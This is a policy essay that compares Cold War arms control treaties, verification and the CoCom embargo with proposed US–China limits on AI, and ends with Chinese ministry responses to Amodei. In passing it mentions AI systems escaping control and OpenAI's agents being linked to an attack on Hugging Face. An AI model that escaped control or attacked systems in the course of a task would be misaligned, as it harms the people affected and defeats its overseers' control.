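Amodei models his speed limit for AI on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Between 1963 and 1987 the two countries signed agreements limiting nuclear tests, missiles, missile defences and biological weapons. Both kept building weapons that the agreements allowed, and the United States and its allies kept an embargo on advanced technology exports to the Soviet bloc.

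### Why enemies might cooperate

The economist Thomas Schelling and his colleague Morton Halperin gave the classic explanation of why enemies would limit arms in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies can share an interest in "the avoidance of war that neither side wants" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, 2019), in spending less on weapons, and in limiting the damage if war comes. In an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) wrote that a Soviet gain was not necessarily an American loss, because both countries could lose.

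An unwanted war could start from fear of a surprise attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would lose 100 if its rival struck first, but only 60 if it struck first itself and destroyed many of the rival's missiles. It would do better to strike once it put the chance of an attack above 60 per cent, and its rival would reason the same way. If both put their missiles on submarines that an attacker cannot find, a country that struck first might lose 95, because its rival could still hit back. Neither would then strike first unless it was almost certain of an attack, so both would be safer without trusting each other more.

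Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, doubts that accidents, surprise attacks or arms races have caused many modern wars. Britain and France had the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century and did not fight each other. Most historians now think political decisions caused the First World War, rather than mobilisation timetables that nobody could stop. Gavin also points out that Schelling himself recommended exploiting the fear of war. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, he advised President Kennedy to plan on using nuclear weapons to frighten Soviet leaders rather than to win battles.

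Wars fought before nuclear weapons are weak evidence about the risk of an accidental nuclear war, since missiles leave leaders far less time to think. Gavin's objection is more useful for explaining the treaties. If political disputes cause wars, governments may have signed because a dispute had eased, not mainly because they feared an accident.

In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer argues that governments use arms control to reduce weapons, to make war less tempting, or to gain an advantage. A government seeking an advantage tries to limit the weapons its rival is better at making, or to postpone a race until it is better placed to win. Both sides can gain an advantage from the same treaty. In 1922 the United States got a 10-to-6 lead over Japan in battleships, but it promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan stronger close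 to home.

### The plan that failed in 1946

The United States made its first proposal in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked the United Nations to create an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and inspect every country. No government would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after these controls were working.

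The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban on the bomb first and controls later. Each plan would have favored the country that proposed it. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its advantage before it could check that anyone else was complying. The talks failed, the United States kept making bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

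### The hotline and the test ban

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. The agreement did not limit weapons, and it needed no inspectors because either side could test the line by sending a message.

That August they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty with Britain. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's borders. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

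The United States was far ahead at the time. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes Richard Nixon, who later recalled that the United States had a ten-to-one superiority during the Cuban crisis. Both countries kept testing underground and adding to their arsenals. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the treaty might even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing.

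According to Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), the Soviet Union signed the treaty, which did nothing to close the gap in weapons, because its leaders feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. A country without them would find them much harder to develop if it could not test in the atmosphere. American and Soviet officials also reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and that the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

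### Stopping other countries

Fear of other countries' bombs also led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. McNamara had thought that as many as seven countries besides West Germany, including China, could soon have a nuclear weapon, and China tested one in October 1964. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do not divert material from civilian plants. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. They promised to pursue disarmament, but the treaty set no dates or numbers.

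The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require either superpower to give up any missiles, and the Soviet Union was building them quickly to catch up with the United States. But both had to compromise over Europe. The United States quietly dropped a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union stopped demanding an explicit ban on training American allies to deliver American weapons in wartime. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa still refused to sign. Many governments that did sign disliked that the superpowers had cooperated to preserve their own dominance.

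### SALT I and the weapons it left out

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles) for five years. The terms and numbers here come from Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), which reproduces the text with a commentary.

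| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 (estimate) |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Neither country could start building fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972. Each could add submarine launchers up to its limit, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. The United States could therefore reach its limit of 710 submarine launchers by dismantling 54 old land-based ones. Both countries could modernise the missiles they had.

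The United States and the Soviet Union relied mostly on satellites to check each other's compliance with SALT I. No inspectors visited missile sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were meant to observe, and a joint commission dealt with questions about compliance.

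The negotiators wrote rules that satellites could check. A satellite can measure a silo but cannot see the missile inside, so they agreed that modernised silos could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Mobile launchers are much harder to count, so the United States wanted to ban them. The Soviet Union refused, and the agreement left them out. The American delegation could only declare that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

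The most important omission was MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. In the forces the two countries were permitted, the Soviet Union had about 38 per cent more launchers at the starting levels. But the United States had about 60 per cent more warheads, according to a June 1972 letter cited by Kieninger, in which Alexander Haig, a White House official, put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones.

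MIRVs also made striking first more tempting. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all 1,000 can destroy only 500 silos, leaving the victim 500 missiles to fire back. With three per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and still have 333. Missiles on submarines reduced this danger, but neither country wanted to depend on them alone.

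American officials had a chance to stop MIRVs early. The United States began testing them in August 1968. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. Counting them would have required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the American arms control agency, proposed that both countries stop where they were. He warned that if they limited some weapons and left others unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels."

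Nixon refused because he wanted to keep the American lead in technology. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told senators in June 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Kieninger considers Nixon's decision a self-defeating mistake because it gave the Soviet Union a chance to overtake the United States.

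Maurer (2022) takes a more favourable view in *Competitive Arms Control*, arguing that American leaders used the talks to steer competition towards areas where the United States was strong. Cameron adds that new weapons helped Nixon win over conservatives and the Defense Department, and reassured allies who might otherwise have built their own bombs. Getting any agreement may therefore have required some new weapons. This argument is weaker for MIRVs, because a ban would have bound the Soviet Union as well.

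### Two reasons to limit missile defences

The other SALT I agreement was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against incoming missiles. If one country could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation, it would have less reason to fear starting a war, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, with 100 launchers at each, according to the reference entry *SALT Treaties*. The two countries later cut this to one site each. The treaty also limited the power of large radars, which take years to build and are easy to see, so that neither country could quietly prepare a nationwide defence.

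American officials supported these limits for opposite reasons. Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers thought missile defences made war more likely. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard thought the United States could build much better defences than the Soviet Union, and wanted 12 sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over paying for the first two, and the vice-president broke the tie. According to Maurer, Laird and Packard then came to support strict limits, because if Congress would not pay for more American sites, a treaty would at least stop the Soviet Union from building more.

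They also made sure that the United States could resume the competition later. The treaty permitted research and some testing, and either country could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. It gave Smith and Rogers immediate limits and gave Laird and Packard time to improve American technology. The United States withdrew in June 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, after supporters of missile defence had come to believe that the technology was ready. Maurer argues that those who wanted an advantage had planned from the start to leave the treaty eventually, though it lasted thirty years.

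### A ban that nobody could check

The much broader Biological Weapons Convention, also of 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons altogether. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. The convention provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

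The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

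American and Soviet scientists had good reason to fear the same diseases, but the Soviet government still made them into weapons. Shared fear of AI-assisted biological weapons may therefore not be enough to make governments obey a ban that covers their own laboratories as well as terrorists.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union accepted inspections it had refused for decades. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

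The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Inspectors then visited the sites to confirm the numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned at short notice to look for violations. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A complete ban made inspection easier, because a single banned missile in service would prove a violation and nobody had to count how many remained. Both countries kept their long-range missiles and could still build shorter-range ones for ships and aircraft.

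In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to verify limits on nuclear tests together before relying on them. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that distant earthquake sensors could measure Soviet tests accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. One method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened indicated the size of the explosion. The scientists could compare that result with readings from earthquake sensors.

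Both countries went on testing after the experiment, which set no limits itself. But it gave negotiators evidence about what each method could do, and in 1990 they agreed on new verification rules that allowed the 1974 treaty to come into force. Neither government had to trust the other's claims about the equipment, because each had used it at the other's test site.

### The embargo that ran alongside

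Throughout these negotiations, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which existed from 1949 to 1994. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools. Any member could block an exception, but each government enforced the rules through its own laws.

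The CoCom embargo is the closest Cold War parallel to today's chip controls, and it did not prevent arms control. The Soviet Union signed every treaty described here while the embargo was in force, and none of them required the West to lift it. This suggests that a country under an embargo may still sign some safety agreements. The precedent is weaker evidence about a speed limit on AI, because the Soviet Union could make its own missiles and warheads without the embargoed goods. China still needs foreign chips for much of the work that a speed limit would cover.

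The United States also made exceptions to the embargo, and companies in allied countries violated it. In 1972, the year of SALT I, the Nixon administration approved the sale of machines for grinding tiny ball bearings. Critics later claimed that the machines had helped make Soviet missiles more accurate. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The sale became a scandal in 1987, but the United States still signed the INF Treaty that December.

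The CoCom embargo probably did more to hold back Soviet computing than Soviet nuclear weapons. Despite the embargo, the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in missile launchers, but it stayed behind in computers and spent years copying IBM's designs. Soviet industry's many problems also contributed to the lag in computing.

### Did agreement need superiority or equality?

Anthropic believes engagement with China will go best while the United States has a large lead. The Soviet Union's responses to American proposals offer some evidence on this. The table includes a 1964 proposal to freeze the number of strategic weapons.

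| Proposal | Balance at the time | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Refused |
| Test ban, 1963 | Large American lead | Signed |
| Freeze, 1964 | Large American lead | Refused |
| Non-proliferation, 1968 | Shrinking American lead | Signed |
| SALT I, 1972 | Soviet lead in launchers, American lead in warheads | Signed |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | United States had given up its programme | Signed, then cheated |
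| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet lead in the missiles covered | Signed |

The Soviet Union would sign agreements while it was behind, but not ones that would have kept it behind in its most important weapons. Kieninger says it rejected the 1964 freeze because the freeze would have cemented American superiority. President Johnson tried again in June 1967, when he met the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, in New Jersey. Kosygin changed the subject whenever Johnson raised strategic weapons. Soviet leaders were in the middle of a huge arms build-up and wanted to negotiate only once they had caught up. They agreed to talks in 1968, and SALT I followed when the two forces were roughly equal.

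Equality also changed American behaviour. When Nixon took office, the United States was ahead in MIRVs and he would not give them up. He accepted limits on launchers, which the Soviet Union was still building while Congress was reluctant to pay for new American programmes. Cameron writes that Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about SALT I but could not get a better deal. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter about the American negotiator Paul Nitze, adds that Nixon and Kissinger wanted an agreement before the 1972 election and cared little about its details.

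An American lead did sometimes help to secure arms limits. Soviet negotiators were especially worried about American missile defences, and Nixon used that worry to get limits on Soviet missiles. In 1979 NATO answered new Soviet missiles by planning to deploy its own in Europe while offering talks, and the INF Treaty later removed both sets of missiles. In each case, though, the United States accepted limits on the weapons that had given it leverage. Amodei, by contrast, proposes to keep the chip controls and the lead they protect.

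These cases are too few to prove a rule, and the Cuban crisis, the German question and changes of leader all affected the results. The INF Treaty also owed a great deal to Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. Still, the cases suggest that Anthropic's view is more likely to be right about hotlines, incident reports and keeping weapons from others than about a speed limit that would hold China in second place. But the Soviet Union refused a freeze when it expected to catch up, and China might accept a limit if it did not expect to.

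### Hostile words in 1963 and the 1980s

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He praised the Soviet people's courage and their sacrifices in the Second World War, and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere if other countries did the same. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and negotiators finished the test ban treaty within seven weeks.

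Kennedy still criticised communism, calling it "profoundly repugnant" in the same speech. Sixteen days later, in West Berlin, he mocked people who thought the West could work with the communists. The Soviet Union signed the treaty anyway. Kennedy's gentler language probably helped, but he had also offered to stop testing, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to sign after the Cuban crisis.

Relations worsened at first under Ronald Reagan. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and two weeks later he announced research into a new missile defence. That September the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said recent events had ended any illusion that American policy might improve. Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks in November as American missiles began arriving in West Germany, and the missiles' arrival explains the walkout better than the "evil empire" speech does.

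Reagan's early policies also lost him support in the West. Cameron credits anti-nuclear protests in the United States and Western Europe with helping to push the White House towards talks. In January 1984 Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech, but he made little progress with Moscow until Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. Reagan's harsh language did not make an agreement impossible, but it may have delayed one and made the early 1980s more dangerous. When a reporter in Moscow asked him in May 1988 whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he said no, adding that he had been talking about another time.

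## Does the Cold War precedent apply to AI?

Amodei has compared AI to several older technologies, and the comparisons suggest different policies. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that AI would reset geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", which suggests keeping it from rivals. In the same essay, he said that today's models are more like cars, airplanes or drugs, and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The airplane comparison seems to give less support for keeping AI from China, since American companies sell airliners there. He added that later models might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", and by September he was citing the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union.

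Verification researchers use the comparison more hopefully. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment and Project Vela, an American programme to develop methods for detecting nuclear tests, as models for the research that AI needs. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, accuses Amodei of following a "Cold War playbook". Both uses have some basis, since the treaties and the embargo existed at the same time. But AI differs from missiles in ways that could make the treaties a poor guide.

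### How AI differs from missiles

Governments owned the missiles, but private companies build frontier AI, so each government would have to bind its own companies before it could keep a treaty. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem because they also visit commercial power plants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would disadvantage their nuclear industries. Countries with nuclear weapons eased this fear by volunteering to open their own commercial plants to inspectors. Japan pushed for especially strict rules on keeping what inspectors saw confidential, and AI companies would want similar protection.

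Software is a bigger departure from the Cold War precedent. A government that wants a hundred more missiles has to build them, but a company can copy a model's weights to another data centre. A treaty therefore could not usefully count models, though it could count advanced chips, which are physical and hard to make. Baker limits his argument to rules on training that needs thousands of these chips.

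AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. A five-year training cap, like SALT I's freeze on launchers, would soon be out of date. If training efficiency keeps improving tenfold a year, as IFP thinks it may, companies could get 100,000 times as much out of the same compute by the time the cap expired. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each revision would reopen the argument about who loses most.

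AI's commercial value makes it more expensive to limit than missiles were. Missile limits saved the US and Soviet governments money, but limits on AI would reduce companies' revenue and deprive customers of useful products. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing civilian nuclear power under inspection.

Cold War treaties mostly dealt with what an enemy might do on purpose, whereas an AI system that escaped control could harm the country that built it. This difference could discourage governments from cheating on AI limits, since they would share the danger, although the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that some might cheat anyway.

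### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a theory that helps show which differences matter most. In 2016, countries spent about 2.2 per cent of world output on their armed forces. Two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money by cutting back together, but they seldom do. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a country can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in.

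Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors may see too much. Monitoring has to be good enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the other side would gain by attacking or by building more weapons. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the rivals cannot make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

In a simplified version of their model, a country that cheats pays a cost k for a chance λ of getting a new weapon before its rival can respond. The weapon is worth G more to the country than what it would have if its rival punished it. Keeping the deal is worth up to S, which the country loses if inspectors catch it or the weapon appears. If inspectors have a chance τ of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the country will keep its promise when:

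(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

With the invented values λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 60, inspectors have to catch at least 44 per cent of unfinished attempts. If the weapon is worth 90 instead of 60, they have to catch 78 per cent. If any inspections that catch more than 60 per cent would also expose dangerous military secrets, the rivals could agree to ban the weapon worth 60, but not the one worth 90.

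Fear of losing control of AI could make a deal easier to reach. If the cheater's leaders saw a one-in-three chance that a forbidden AI system worth 90 would escape and be worth nothing to them, its expected value would fall to 60. But they would have to believe in the danger, so evidence of real accidents matters to diplomats as well as engineers. A higher chance of quick success makes a deal harder to reach. In the example with a prize of 60, raising the cheater's chance from 10 to 15 per cent raises the detection rate that inspectors need from 44 to 76 per cent.

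Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons work. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide. Chinese officials would face a milder version of Saddam's problem if American agencies used what inspectors found to enforce export controls, as IFP's recommendations would allow.

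A country may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s British officials opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how small Britain's stocks of war material had become. If China were short of chips, its government might not want Washington to know the size of the shortage.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between the two requirements. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. For the INF Treaty, American officials devised a factory sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The power monitors that researchers are testing for AI chips have a similar purpose.

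Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the 1964 missile freeze had failed because satellites had improved. But the Soviet Union also caught up with the United States in launchers between the two, which could also explain the different outcomes. Good monitoring may be necessary for many agreements but not sufficient.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties determine how much this complicates arms control agreements. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When both use it widely, close inspection exposes many secrets unrelated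 to the agreement.

They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| Uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and modern space systems: almost no agreements |

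Space technology moved from the easiest group to the hardest. In 1967 governments could ban nuclear weapons in orbit because American officials were confident they could recognise such weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a possible weapon, and American negotiators struggled to find an acceptable way to prove it was harmless.

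Vaynman and Volpe place AI alongside cyber weapons in what they call the "dead zone". They expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, because inspectors would have to examine the software to learn its purpose, and doing so would reveal too much. They suggest that governments restrict how countries use AI instead of what they can build, but concede that the response would then come only after the damage.

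Their evidence for this prediction is indirect because they excluded components such as microprocessors, as well as technologies that only improve other weapons, and much military AI belongs in those categories. A cap on training runs would also avoid part of the problem they describe. Because the cap would apply to every large run, inspectors would only have to distinguish large training runs from other computing, without determining whether a model was for civilian or military use.

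The cap would achieve this by restricting civilian work too. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when governments could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, at enormous cost to their economies. A cap on only the largest training runs would cost much less, but inspectors would still enter data centres full of commercial secrets, and perhaps military ones.

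### A hotline and a cap on training runs

Both theories suggest that an incident hotline would be much easier to agree on than a cap on training.

| | Incident hotline | Cap on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| What each side promises | To report dangerous accidents and answer questions | To train no model above a set amount of compute |
| What it could gain by cheating | It avoids embarrassment and protects some secrets | It might take the lead in AI |
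| What the other side has to monitor | Very little | Chips, data centres and the work inside them |
| What monitoring might expose | Only what a government chooses to report | Company methods, customer data and military projects |

In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, the gain from cheating on a hotline agreement is close to zero. This makes the right-hand side negative, so neither government needs inspectors to make the other comply. The similarity between military and civilian AI does not matter either, because a hotline limits neither. A hotline is also an agreement about behaviour, which is the kind Vaynman and Volpe favour.

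A hotline could fail because a government might stay silent about an accident that revealed how capable its AI had become. The government might also not know about the accident. OpenAI, for example, took days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Each government would therefore have to require its companies to report accidents quickly, which it can do through domestic law without inspecting anyone abroad.

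A training cap offers large rewards for cheating and requires intrusive monitoring, but Baker is cautiously optimistic about rules on large training runs because nuclear negotiators overcame comparable obstacles. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. He roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear non-proliferation inspections. He thinks the remaining obstacles would be manageable if researchers first developed secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data.

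He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen quickly. Every strong nuclear inspection system followed a weaker one. Non-proliferation inspectors began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. The two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

Starting small can leave secret facilities uninspected. Early inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on plants that governments had declared, and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Governments greatly strengthened the rules after learning how close Iraq had come to a bomb. An AI agreement that covered only registered data centres would have the same gap, and waiting a few years to close it might be too long.

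Baker reports no known major failure of the strongest nuclear systems, but few countries have tried to cheat them. He counts Iran as the only known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme under the strengthened non-proliferation rules. Under the three missile treaties with extensive inspections, the only allegation of serious secret cheating concerned a Russian missile. Even if inspectors normally missed one cheater in three, they would have about a 44 per cent chance of catching two out of two. The record would also omit any country that cheated without being caught.

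In 2023, Baker thought governments would not accept monitoring as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority. The incidents of 2026 have probably weakened that objection. His argument still covers only training on large numbers of chips, not the research that finished models do.

### Which safety methods can rivals share?

Rivals can also help make each other's technology safer without limiting it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studies this kind of help in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). One of his examples is the permissive action link, a lock that stops people without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s, American officials shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union. In the 1990s, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear weapons but refused China's request for help with the locks.

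Ding argues that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether countries share it. Engineers can build a simple lock for a nuclear weapon from a general description. More advanced safety systems are part of the weapon's design, so to share them, experts from both countries would have to work closely together and might reveal secrets about the weapon.

Accident reports and written procedures for containing AI agents resemble the simple lock. A Chinese lab could learn from them without seeing an American model. Companies could also share general methods for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, but they should be more careful with the test questions, which might contain dangerous information.

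Training methods that make AI follow instructions are harder to share safely, because they can also make it more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful. Detailed help with interpretability could require access to a model's weights. The best methods to share are ones that a rival can use without access to the model and that do little to make the rival's AI more capable. Anthropic could publish many of these and still support export controls.

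The history of US–China nuclear cooperation is less encouraging than the Soviet case. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn, while the United States was the world leader. The gap in AI is much smaller, so American companies could learn more from their Chinese counterparts than American nuclear scientists could from theirs, but they would also have more reason to worry about helping a competitor.

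In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Neither government benefits if terrorists steal nuclear material, so this should be one of the easiest subjects for them to discuss. If rivalry can derail official engagement even here, it may also derail official talks on AI, despite the shared danger.

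### Objections to the precedent

Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control between the United States and its rivals is impossible, because the United States wants to preserve the international order and its rivals want to upset it. Coe and Vaynman, however, conclude that a deal does not require trust if monitoring is good enough, even when one side wants to change the status quo. The Cold War record fits their view better. The Soviet Union wanted to change the world order throughout that period, but it cheated massively only on the biological weapons ban, which nobody could check, and not on the missile limits, which satellites could check.

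Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks why adversaries would negotiate at all, a question that comes before verification. Better inspection technology will not produce an agreement if Trump does not want to slow down or if Chinese leaders expect to catch up. Cameron argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Washington and Beijing may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and smaller states. But Chinese companies still release strong open-weight models, so this interest does not yet appear to matter much to Beijing.

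### Counting the goods under embargo

The Cold War precedent supports Anthropic's position best on hotlines, accident reports and simple safety methods. These need little monitoring, and most of the differences between AI and missiles hardly affect them. The precedent partly supports a future cap on training, if governments begin registering chips and testing inspection methods well before they need the cap. It offers almost no support for a speed limit on AI research, because Cold War inspectors never had to measure how quickly a rival was making discoveries.

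Another weakness of the Cold War embargo as a precedent for intrusive AI inspections is that the embargo and the treaty mostly covered different things. The inspectors at Votkinsk were watching for missiles, not for Western computers smuggled past CoCom, so Soviet officials could show them what the treaty covered without exposing a smuggling network. Inspectors enforcing a training cap in China would be counting the same chips that the United States was trying to keep out.

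## How have Chinese officials and researchers responded to Anthropic?

The Chinese government would want to know the motives of those proposing inspections before it let foreign inspectors count chips in its data centres. Chinese state media have concluded that Anthropic wants to protect its business and hold China back. The ministries have been more careful, and some of the country's best-known AI scientists worry about the same dangers as Amodei.

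### What the ministries said

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, and a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about it two days later. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as replying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

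Guo's Chinese wording was less clear than "fearmongering", which suggests he thought Amodei was exaggerating the dangers of AI. In *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 吴 and 曹 (2026) write that he objected to "various threat narratives" (各种威胁叙事). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* also translates the phrase as "threat narratives". These could be narratives about the threat from AI or from China. Xinhua's headline suggests AI, but the reporter's question had also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security, so Guo may have meant both.

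His answer the next day suggests that he thought the dangers were real. *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义* (邵 and 吴, 2026) reports him as saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He noted that Chinese authorities had issued version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework the day before. He added that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main forum.

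A reporter also asked how China assessed the risk of AI being used to make biological weapons, the subject on which Amodei most hopes for an agreement. In Xinhua's account, Guo said China took every kind of AI risk seriously, but he did not mention biological weapons or say whether China would consider slowing down. So in his two answers he neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's proposals.

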